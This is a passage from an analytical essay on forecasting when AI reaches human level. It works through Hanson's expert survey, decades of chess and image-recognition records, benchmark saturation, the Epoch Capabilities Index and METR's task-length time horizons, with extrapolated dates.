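| Hanson's survey, 2012–2017 | About 15 | 372 |
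| 2016 survey, all | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, 20 or more years in the area | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, 10 or more years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |

The same question thus gave answers that differed by a factor of ten, partly because different kinds of experts answered it. Hanson's experts all had about 20 years' experience and worked on subjects such as knowledge representation, which did not appear in the 2016 survey. Restricting the 2016 survey to people with that much experience raises its median from 36 years to 142, though the higher figure comes from only eight people.

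AI Impacts suggests two reasons why experience matters so much. Progress may have come mostly in recent years, so veterans are averaging a fast period with a long slow one. In 2016, 67% of respondents said that progress in their area was accelerating, which supports this explanation. Alternatively, newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen because they cannot compare it with earlier excitement. The answers also show some sign of loose judgement. Respondents who named machine learning as a whole implied 32 years, and those who named a narrower area implied 44, although human-level machine learning in general should include the narrower areas.

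The 36-year median matches what the same survey found when researchers asked directly for the date of high-level machine intelligence. This is weaker support than it looks, because answers to the direct question differed considerably depending on its wording.

Another uncertainty comes from AI Impacts' assumption that human-level AI would arrive when the median area reached human level. Human-level performance in a few areas might be enough, or an area that does not yet exist might be essential. Science probably depends more on language and reasoning than on robotic grasping, so the median area may be a poor guide to when AI could automate science.

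### How much depends on steady speed

Hanson's division assumes that the average speed of the past will continue. If a field covered 10% of the distance in 20 years, 180 years remain at that speed. But if its pace has been doubling every five years and continues to, human level is about 16 years away. If the field covered 1 unit of distance in its first five years, it covered 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units in 20 years. Those 15 units are 10% of the distance, so 135 remain. The next 15 years cover 16 + 32 + 64 = 112 units, and the last 23 take a little over a year.

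| Pace of progress | Years left if 20 years covered 10% | Years left if 20 years covered 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 180 | 380 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 49 | 68 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 30 | 39 |
| Doubles every 5 years | 16 | 21 |

At constant speed, an expert who answers 5% instead of 10% adds 200 years to the forecast. If the pace doubles every five years, the same change adds only five years. The fraction Hanson collected hardly matters when progress accelerates this quickly. The forecast then depends mainly on how fast the pace doubles, but his respondents mostly said only whether they had noticed acceleration.

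Acceleration can explain at least part of the gap between veterans and newcomers. In the same example, where the field's pace doubles every five years, somebody who arrived five years ago has seen the field complete 8 of the 143 units that then remained, or 5.6%. By Hanson's formula, that implies 84 more years, against 180 for a colleague with 20 years' experience, although both have judged the field correctly. Acceleration at this rate therefore makes the newcomer's estimate roughly half the veteran's. The difference in the 2016 survey, 24 years against 142, is much larger, so either progress had accelerated more sharply or the newcomers were also too optimistic.

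Assuming that progress continues at a steady speed also has strange implications for computing power. Computation kept getting much cheaper during the 20 years that Hanson's experts looked back on, and progress at the same speed presumably requires its price to keep falling. If the price halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed for the near future, it halves about 149 times in 372 years, and computation becomes 10^45 times cheaper. The money that bought GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP would then buy 10^68 FLOP, far more than the 10^41 FLOP of Cotra's evolution anchor, the most demanding of her six.

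Human-level AI seems unlikely to need so much more computation than evolution used. Long before AI used that much, the fall in the price of computation would also hit physical limits, and the steady speed would presumably end. A better reading of the experts' answers is that perceived progress comes late, so experts report small fractions of the distance covered while inputs grow from a low base and large fractions near the end. The argument is weaker if progress depends mainly on new ideas rather than computing power, because cheaper computation would then not shorten the wait. It also doesn't show that acceleration will last. Spending on the largest training runs cannot keep growing much faster than the economy, and several of the shorter timelines in the table need the pace to keep doubling for decades.

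### What the subfields have done since

Each answer Hanson received implies a date for its own field, so we can compare some of these dates with later events. The dates below come from applying his formula to individual replies.

| Field | Answer | Human level at constant speed |
|---|---|---|
| Processing of language (Claire Cardie, 2013) | 20% in 20 years | 2093 |
| Language (Henry Kautz, 2016) | 10%, with recent acceleration | 2196 |
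| Robotics (Jeff Legault, 2016) | 5%, with recent acceleration | 2396 |
| Robotic grasping (Aaron Dollar, 2014) | Under 1%, with acceleration | After 3990 |

Language processing has advanced far faster than this. In 2014 Peter Norvig, then at Google, told Hanson that the field still had far to go on answering deeper questions. Ten years later, according to Erdil, many language models could read 50,000 words in about ten seconds and answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy. Whether this amounts to human level depends on the standard, since Kannegieter's complaint about invented facts also applies to language. But Kautz's date of 2196 now looks much too late by any reasonable standard. His remark that progress had noticeably accelerated over the previous five years was more informative than his 10% figure.

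Progress in vision is harder to score because the only answer about it came from Timothy Meese, who gave 5% with a slowdown in 2014. He studies early visual processing in people, so he may not have been judging computers at all. Computer vision was changing quickly by then. Erdil estimates that programs first matched people at outlining each cat in a photograph in the 2010s. That is only one visual task, but someone surveyed in 2012 could easily have thought it was far off.

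Robotics has stayed much closer to the pessimistic answers. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed robots on specific tasks and found them reliable mainly where people can design the surroundings to suit the machine. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks objects as different as books and bags of sweets from warehouse shelves at close to human speed, and roboticists put reliability in such warehouses above 99%. That is already more than Dollar's answer implied after 12 years. But they found that robots could do only parts of flat-pack furniture assembly, with a person still driving the screws. One company's robots succeeded about half the time on a set of tasks that included turning a key in a lock.

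Experts in fields only a few years from rapid change gave much the same answers as experts in fields that would change slowly. The comparison covers a handful of people, so it cannot show how reliable such judgements are in general, but it gives little reason to take a low estimate of progress as a sign that human level is far away.

Forecasters have kept using the question. The wiki article *Fractional progress argument for AI timelines* quotes an Open Philanthropy report that asks how close the best systems are to AGI and how long the rest would take at the current rate. It adds that MTAIR, a project that maps the arguments about AI risk, includes the method among its ways of estimating a date. Davidson's judgement that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research is similar, but it estimates a share of tasks, whereas Hanson's experts estimated a share of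 a distance. Researchers can list tasks and test AI on each, but the remaining tasks may be much harder than those already done, so even an accurate 2.5% could not simply go into Hanson's formula.

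## What decades of test results show

Hanson's experts had to judge progress from memory, but for a few tasks researchers have kept scores, some for decades. A forecaster can use these records to check how regular progress has been and how long machines took to go from beginner level to the level of the best humans.

### Chess, the longest record

Chess players' strength is measured with Elo ratings, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should take about 64% of the points in a long series of games, and one rated 400 above should take about 91%. A beginner is rated around 800. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating on record, 2,882, in 2014.

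*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives a rating of about 800 for the 1957 Bernstein program, apparently the first to play the complete game, though AI Impacts could not find the source of that rating. The best programs were near 2,000 by 1980. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. Winning one match does not show that a player is stronger overall, so AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902 on a Swedish rating list, above the highest human rating to that point, Kasparov's 2,851. This comparison is rough because the Swedish ratings come from programs playing one another. *Historic trends in chess AI*, another AI Impacts page, dates superhuman chess to the Deep Blue match instead. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3,558.

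Katja Grace found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) that the best chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. At that rate, each year's best program would score about 57% of the points against the previous year's best.

A forecaster in 1980 could have used this trend to estimate when chess programs would match the best human players. The best programs were then 851 points below the rating Kasparov later reached. At 50 points a year, they would close the gap in 1997. At 40 points a year, the rate L. Stephen Coles calculated in 1994 for the period since 1960, they would close it in 2001. The actual date was 1997 or 2006, depending on which milestone counts. A forecaster in 1980 would have had less data from which to estimate the rate, but even a rough estimate would have given about two decades' warning. This was possible because the Elo scale measured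 both the programs' steady improvement and the strength of the best human players.

The steady pace depended on both faster computers and better programs. Grace estimated that each accounted for about half of the gains in chess. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports a later test with Stockfish, one of the strongest programs. An affordable computer of 2021 ran about 8 times faster than one of 2013, but the 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much computing to match its successor. By this estimate, hardware explains 30–50% of the progress over those years. Such a trend would slow if either computers or programs stopped improving.

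### Whether progress has been smooth

Like chess, most of the other cases in Grace's study improved steadily. Go programs gained about one stone a year for three decades, where a stone is the unit of handicap a stronger player gives a weaker one. The largest number anyone had split into prime factors grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades. Progress was less regular over short periods. In an annual Go challenge against young human players, the record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, and at another point it did not change for three years. Grace concluded that improvements were mostly incremental and fairly smooth on a scale of years.

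She also warned that her sample probably overstated progress, since people tend to publish records for problems that are going well, and qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than vaguer ones. For example, a speech recogniser's error rate on a fixed set of recordings is much easier to measure than the range of rooms, accents and microphones it works with, which matters more to most users.

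AI Impacts then looked for exceptions. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which it began in 2015 and last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 technological trends, from the length of bridges to the brightness of lamps. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity stood at 600 and grew by 2 a year, and a new invention raised it to 800 five years later, the gain of 200 would equal 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that had passed makes it a 95-year jump. They found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. Nuclear weapons, for example, released as much energy per unit of weight as explosives would have reached about 7,000 years later on the earlier trend.

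The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the 32% that had a clear jump of over a century's progress is something like an upper limit for technology in general. The size of a jump also depends on the curve the analyst expects. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead if ships were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on a curve that gets steeper over time.

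None of the AI trends in the study had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The largest in chess, in 2008, was worth four years, and part of it came from a change in the computers used for the rating list. The other case was AlexNet, the neural network whose success in 2012 began the present era of AI. It entered the yearly ImageNet contest, in which programs get five guesses at what a photograph shows. The best error rate in 2010 was 28.2%. In 2012 AlexNet reached 15.3%, while everyone else was at about 25%, according to the computer scientist Yann LeCun. If the others had been improving by 1.6 percentage points a year, AlexNet was about six years ahead of them. That is a small jump by the study's standards, and two years of earlier data are a weak basis for any trend.

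A forecaster needs to know both how far a trend jumped and whether the rate of progress changed afterwards. The flight speed record rose by about 16 miles an hour each year until 1956, when one aircraft set a record 19 years ahead of that trend. After that, the record rose by about 129 miles an hour each year. Image recognition also kept improving quickly after AlexNet. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives an error rate of 4.5% for the best system of 2015.

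Whether this progress sped up or slowed down depends on how one measures it. The error rate fell by about 6.5 percentage points a year from 2010 to 2012 and by only 3.6 a year from 2012 to 2015, which looks like slowing. But it halved every 1.7 years in the second period, compared with every 2.3 years in the first, which looks like speeding up. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) originally described image recognition as slowing but later carried a correction, because a score that cannot exceed 100% must gain fewer points as it gets close. Grace observes more generally that progress that slows on one measure accelerates on some other. She prefers to choose the measure by what people want from the system. Raising a translation program's accuracy from 90% to 91% probably helps its users more than raising it from 30% to 31%.

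Speech recognition is a clear case in which past results misled people. Researchers score it by word error rate, the number of mistakes per hundred words spoken. In 2012 Roger Moore, a speech researcher, argued that errors in conversational speech were levelling off somewhere between 20% and 50%. He had earlier estimated that a system would need at least 600,000 hours of recordings, about 68 years of continuous speech, to transcribe news broadcasts without mistakes. Also in 2012, the computer scientist Ernest Davis thought that most language and vision tasks reach a plateau well below human ability. By 2016 neural networks had cut the error rate on a standard set of telephone conversations to about 6%, roughly the rate Microsoft's researchers reported for professional transcribers. AI Impacts has since added a note to Grace's findings, warning that machine learning sped up after she collected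 them.

Protein-structure prediction improved even more abruptly. Since 1994, research groups have competed every two years to predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, so no program can have seen the answers. Judges score each prediction out of 100. On the hardest proteins, the best scores were around 40 or lower for the decade up to 2016, then just under 60 in 2018 with the first version of AlphaFold, and 87 in 2020 with the second. Extrapolating the results up to 2016 would have put a score of 87 many decades away.

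One measure closer to usefulness is the time a professional needs to correct each word of a machine translation. Translated, an Italian translation company, reported in 2022 that its editors' average had fallen from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to about 2 seconds. Correcting a good human translation takes about 1 second per word, so machine translation would reach that level around 2027 if the pace held. The company has a commercial interest in the result, and the texts and editors changed over the years, but the measure has a real unit and a human level for comparison, as Elo does.

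The long records therefore support extrapolating a few years ahead while the method stays the same. They are a poor guide to when a better method will arrive. In each of the three cases above, the better method was a neural network.

### How wide the human range is

The human range for a task is the distance between a beginner and the best expert. Its width affects how much warning a forecaster gets between AI becoming noticeably competent and AI surpassing everyone. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* treats the range as the interval between AI useful enough to affect the economy and AI capable enough to be dangerous.

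Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, that the range of human intelligence is tiny. He placed a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all near the low end of a long scale. The last two almost touch because their brains have the same parts and differ only in small adjustments, though in daily life the gap between them seems to span the whole scale. The essay is about the design of brains and gives no dates. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) applied the idea to AI, suggesting that it might mean, for example, that a system could match an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

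AI Impacts tested the idea by measuring how long machines took to cross the range of human performance. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), the best Go programs surpassed beginners by 1987 and the best players in 2017. AI Impacts (2020) also gives a figure for English draughts, and has separate pages on the computer strategy game StarCraft (*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020) and on diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs.

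| Task | Range that machines crossed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to above the best human rating | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner to above the best player | Over 30 |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to strong professional | About 21 |
| Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert to expert | About 10 |
| ImageNet photographs | Untrained to trained person | 3 |

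None of these crossings took days, and the diagnosis programs needed a decade for the last part of the range alone. But the longest crossing took 16 times as long as the shortest, which also has the weakest human benchmarks. AI Impacts based the untrained level on five people who tried the task and scored between 74% and 89%, and the trained level on a single annotator who had practised on a few hundred pictures. Most of the slow crossings are in games, as AI Impacts acknowledges in *The range of human intelligence*, so they may be a poor guide to other work.

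The similarity of human brains does not imply that AI will cross the range of human ability quickly either. Grace explains why with an analogy in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). In a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some race along and others barely move. An engineer could fix a slow one in an afternoon, because it already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one. An inventor whose first car moves at two miles an hour still has most of that design work to do. If people differ in ability largely because of harmful mutations, then a less able person is like the broken rocket car, and a machine that performs equally badly is like the inventor's car.

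Grace's argument removes a reason to expect machines to cross the human range quickly, but it does not show that crossings must be slow. The Slate Star Codex essay accepts her data but describes the result as odd, since the gap between a mouse and an average person seems so much larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. One explanation it considers is that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Self-driving cars, for example, react faster than any driver but cope badly with ice or animals on the road, so their overall ability can stay within the human range for years. A reader replied that people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance, which would make long crossings look more common than they are.

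Language models have also crossed the range of human ability more slowly than the "two days in January" picture suggests, though still quickly compared with chess programs. Yudkowsky has since said that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein.

If the range of human scores is wide and AI progress is steady, a trend measured against those scores can give decades of warning, as it did in chess. If the range is narrow, scores that still look poor may be the last warning, and the useful evidence must come from before machines reach the beginner's level. Image classification provided more than 14 years of such evidence, from early programs in 1998 to AlexNet, but a forecaster would have needed to know how an untrained person would score. The range may be wide in science. William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers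 in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. However, it is unclear how much of that difference comes from raw ability and how much from training, and AI would still cross a wide range quickly if it improved fast enough.

### How quickly recent tests ran out

Recent tests of difficult reasoning have lasted much less time than the chess ratings. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. At Tier 4's launch in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected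 set that September and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, 14 months after its launch. The two scores come from different versions of the test, but errors in the first version cannot explain a difference that large.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples, also rose quickly. The best score was about 3% in May 2025, and a developer has since reported 95% for its own model. Developers can choose how to run their own models, so this is weaker evidence than an independent test, but even a considerably lower score would leave little room for the test to measure further progress.

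Once a benchmark is saturated, a system that scores 98% may be much more capable than one that scores 97% in ways the test cannot measure, or it may have scored higher by chance. Scores level off even if systems keep improving, so a forecaster looking at the curve can wrongly conclude that progress has stopped.

Contamination, by contrast, makes a system look better than it is. If a language model's training text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, the model may remember a solution instead of working it out. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues note that researchers have documented this in widely used tests, and they recommend tests whose questions change every month or are kept secret. A milder problem can arise without a leak if developers adjust their systems to do well on the kind of question they know to expect. Grace noticed this possibility in contests between logic-solving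 programs, where the organisers published the problems and later reused some.

Even a clean, high score may be weak evidence of the ability a test is named for. By 2015 the best program labelled ImageNet photographs more accurately than a trained person, but this showed only that it could choose well from a fixed list of categories, which is a small part of seeing. Testers also prefer questions with answers they can check, so mathematics benchmarks don't test the ability to choose which problems to work on. Still, a system that solves nearly all the Tier 4 problems can do a kind of mathematics that some people had expected to take much longer, and a forecaster who relied on that kind of obstacle should move their date earlier.

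### An index that outlives its tests

If single tests last a year or two, a forecaster who wants a longer record has to join them together. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this for about 40 benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method that designers of school examinations use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch builds the index in five steps:

1. Collect the published scores of many AI systems on many benchmarks. Most of the table is blank, since no system has taken every test.
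2. Give each system one unknown number, its capability C. Give each benchmark two, its difficulty D and its slope α, which is how sharply scores rise with capability.
3. Predict each score with the formula below.
4. Have a computer find the values of C, D and α that bring the predictions closest to the real scores, with a penalty for extreme values.
5. Fix the units, because stretching or shifting the whole scale would fit the scores equally well. Epoch does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

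predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With an invented slope of 0.2, a system 10 points above the difficulty scores 88%, one 20 points above scores 98%, and one 30 points above scores 99.8%. The benchmark can barely separate the last two systems, although they are 10 points apart, just like the first two. A harder benchmark can separate them more clearly. Because some systems have scores on both benchmarks, the calculation can place the two on the same scale.

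The index has risen as follows. The first two values come from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and its other editions differ by a few tenths of a point.

| System | Released | Index | Points a year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

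Epoch's analysis uses every record-setting system, not just these four. With data up to December 2025, it found that the best score had grown about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later analysis gives 14 points a year since September 2024. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) estimates that progress became two to three times as fast when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in steps before answering. He adds that other ways of dividing the data show less acceleration. The estimates all show that progress sped up in 2024 and has not slowed since. They differ on how slow it was before, which matters less for a forecast.

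The same figures help explain why benchmarks saturate so quickly. With a slope of 0.2, a system must gain about 29 points to go from 5% to 95% on a benchmark, which takes about two years at 15 points a year. This matches the lifetime Sarma and colleagues give for leading benchmarks. A benchmark with a steeper slope would saturate sooner.

A system that is excellent at programming and poor at everything else could have the same index as one that is fairly good at everything. The benchmarks also lean towards questions with clear answers. The comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra depends on a chain of systems and tests in between, because the tests that were hard for GPT-4 are too easy to show what the newer model can do.

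The main limit on using the index to forecast timelines is that its scale has no human level marked on it. A chess forecaster could subtract the best program's rating from the champion's and divide by the yearly gain, but the index has no equivalent of the champion's rating. At 15 points a year, AI would reach human-level science in early 2028 if that level is 190 and in 2035 if it is 300, and nobody has good grounds for choosing either number. Giving the tests to people would not settle this, because one person would fail most of the specialist papers, a team of experts would do well on nearly all of them, and neither result would show how high a system must score before it can run a research project. The index might even pass any such mark while AI still lacked an ability that none of the 40 benchmarks tests.

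## Task length as a measure of progress

Ranking tasks by how long they take a skilled person gives a scale measured in human working time, which the Epoch index lacks. If AI systems could do ten-minute tasks two years ago and can do ten-hour tasks now, a forecaster can compare that progress with the rough length of a scientist's project. Karnofsky considered such a ranking in 2021, and Cotra had already used task length for a different purpose.

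### From Cotra's horizon to t-AGI

Cotra's biological anchors report assumed that a longer task horizon would make a training run more expensive. It did not use task length to describe what any existing system could do.

In a 2023 post, Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, defined levels of AI ability by the time experts are given for a task. He called a system a "t-AGI" if it does better on most cognitive tasks than most experts who have an amount of time t, so a one-month AGI would have to beat experts who get a month for each task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that Ngo thought a one-month AGI would necessarily surpass people at writing large software applications, founding start-ups and making novel scientific discoveries. Forecasters of automated science could use one-month AGI as a threshold, though a debatable one, since many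 research projects take years.

Nobody can test a system on "most cognitive tasks", so Kwa and colleagues used only software and research-engineering tasks that a program can score. They work mainly at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. They measured how long a task can be before an AI system fails half the time, and they call that length the system's 50% time horizon. They stress that a one-month horizon on software tasks is not the same as Ngo's one-month AGI.

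Measuring task length avoids the problem of saturated benchmarks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody had written a test with questions easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. METR could combine an easy test with a hard one because it measured both by how long the same people took to complete the tasks.

When task length grows by doublings, disagreement about the endpoint also shifts the forecast date less. On the Epoch index, choosing an endpoint of 300 instead of 190 delays the date by about seven years. Choosing a working year instead of a working month as the required task length delays it by a little over a year if the horizon doubles every four months, because a working year is 12 times as long, or 3.6 doublings.

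### How METR measures a time horizon

1. Choose the tasks. The 2025 study used 170 in three groups: 66 single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours, and 7 machine-learning projects of eight hours each. One short task asks which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task asks for a program that converts data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.
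2. Time skilled people on them. METR collected over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, from professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the time instead.
3. Run AI agents on the same tasks. An agent is a model together with software that lets it run commands and see the results. Each agent tries each task about eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure.
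4. Fit a curve that relates each agent's success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
6. Plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same space, and fit a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in the fourth step is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

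where t is the length of the task, h is the agent's time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 4 hours, and β is such that its odds of success halve whenever the task becomes twice as long. It would then succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks, 33% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The formula is close to the one behind the Epoch index, except that METR takes difficulty from the human times.

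A horizon of 12 hours means that METR expects the agent to succeed about half the time on tasks like these that take a person 12 hours. The agent may finish such a task in minutes, and it can't necessarily do everything a person can do in 12 hours.

### The series so far

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | About 30 seconds |
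| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Measured in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The GPT-2 figure comes from Kwa and colleagues, and several of the later ones come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR changed its task set between the two publications. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 and removed or repaired tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring (METR, 2026). It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

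In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its statistical model, which lowered its task-length estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Its first estimate for Opus 4.6, before the correction, was about 14.5 hours. Its January estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5.3 hours, while Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary page that draws on METR's data file, gives about 4.9. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so the correction shifts a forecast by only a month or two.

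The last row is a lower bound because Mythos Preview had reached the limit of what the test could measure. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced METR's new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says that the set includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did much worse on tasks that called for judgement.

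### How fast the horizon doubles, and what follows

The doubling time depends on the years and the tasks that go into the fit.

| Period | Task set | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 207 days |
| Since 2019 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days |
| Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days |

The doubling time of about seven months has a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Newsroom America reports four months, which is close to the fit since 2023. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, doubling every four months by 8, and doubling every 89 days by 17.

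The rows for 2023 onwards show that the choice of tasks also matters, since the new task set alone shortened the doubling time by a fifth. Kwa and colleagues found a larger difference when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on those problems, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for 2024 models. They think this is partly because the SWE-bench Verified annotators underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which made early models look worse than they were.

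A forecaster turns a doubling time into a date by counting the doublings between the present horizon and the target. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 13.9 times the present horizon of 12 hours, or 3.8 doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes 15 months from February 2026. The table gives the same calculation for other targets.

| Target horizon | Doublings from 12 hours | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
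|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.7 | July 2026 | September 2026 | February 2027 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | May 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | December 2027 | July 2028 | June 2030 |

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues made the same extrapolation from the seven-month trend and got a central date of mid-2029 for a one-month horizon. They added that the date would be in 2027, or even late 2026, if the faster trend since 2024 continued. Horizons have since followed the faster trend. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Ten months later, Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. A seven-month doubling time would have led to about 5 hours by then, and a four-month doubling time to about 10.

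Evidence after that is weaker. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) reports a November 2026 estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best models. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made the estimate by converting Anthropic's internal capability index into task length. Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a four-month doubling time would give about 57 hours by then, and a seven-month one about 29. If Todd's figure refers to 50% success, as it appears to, it fits a doubling time of five to seven months. But his figure is a conversion, not a measurement, and the 12-hour starting point is also uncertain.

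*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend lines to the same targets, leaving out models with time horizons above 16 hours. It describes the dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace products, and notes that its error bands account for the choice of models in the fit but not for METR's choice of tasks.

### Half the time, or four times in five

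Work that matters usually requires a success rate above 50%. Kwa and colleagues also computed 80% horizons, which were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. Reaching a given horizon at 80% instead of 50% therefore takes 2 to 2.6 more doublings, or eight to ten months if horizons double every four months. The gap may be widening, since METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours at 50% and about an hour at 80%.

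*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives a simple model of the gap between the task lengths at which agents succeed 50% and 80% of the time. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the agent's half-life is the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 12-hour half-life would succeed on 80% of tasks that take 3.9 hours and on 99% of tasks that take about 10 minutes. The measured gap between 50% and 80% is wider than the model implies, so the model, if anything, overstates the length of tasks that agents can complete at high reliability.

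How much reliability a user needs depends on whether mistakes are easy to spot. If a program can check the answer, the user can run the agent three times and keep an attempt that works. This would raise a 50% chance of success to 88% if the attempts were independent, but they usually aren't. For example, an agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half also scores 50%, and running it again doesn't help. If nobody can check the answer quickly, as in much of science, the user has to rely on the first attempt.

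Data from inside OpenAI suggest that the choice of success rate can also change the measured speed of progress. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Logistic curves through the midpoints of these ranges give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

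The curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. They are still close to Naam's estimates of the 80% horizon, which are about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 minutes in Google's. Naam concludes that improvement on real work is much slower than the forecasts assume. On this rough calculation, that holds for 80% success but not for 50%.

### Whose hours

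METR's human testers were skilled but new to each task's code and circumstances. Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of this on a small set of changes to METR's own software, where contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times. A 12-hour horizon may therefore correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work by someone who knows the project well. If a month-long task is one that takes a maintainer a month, the extrapolation needs another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. With a four-month doubling time, this moves the projected date from May 2027 to between March and October 2028.

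Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the group of testers was small and unrepresentative, drawn largely from METR's peers. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times could matter:

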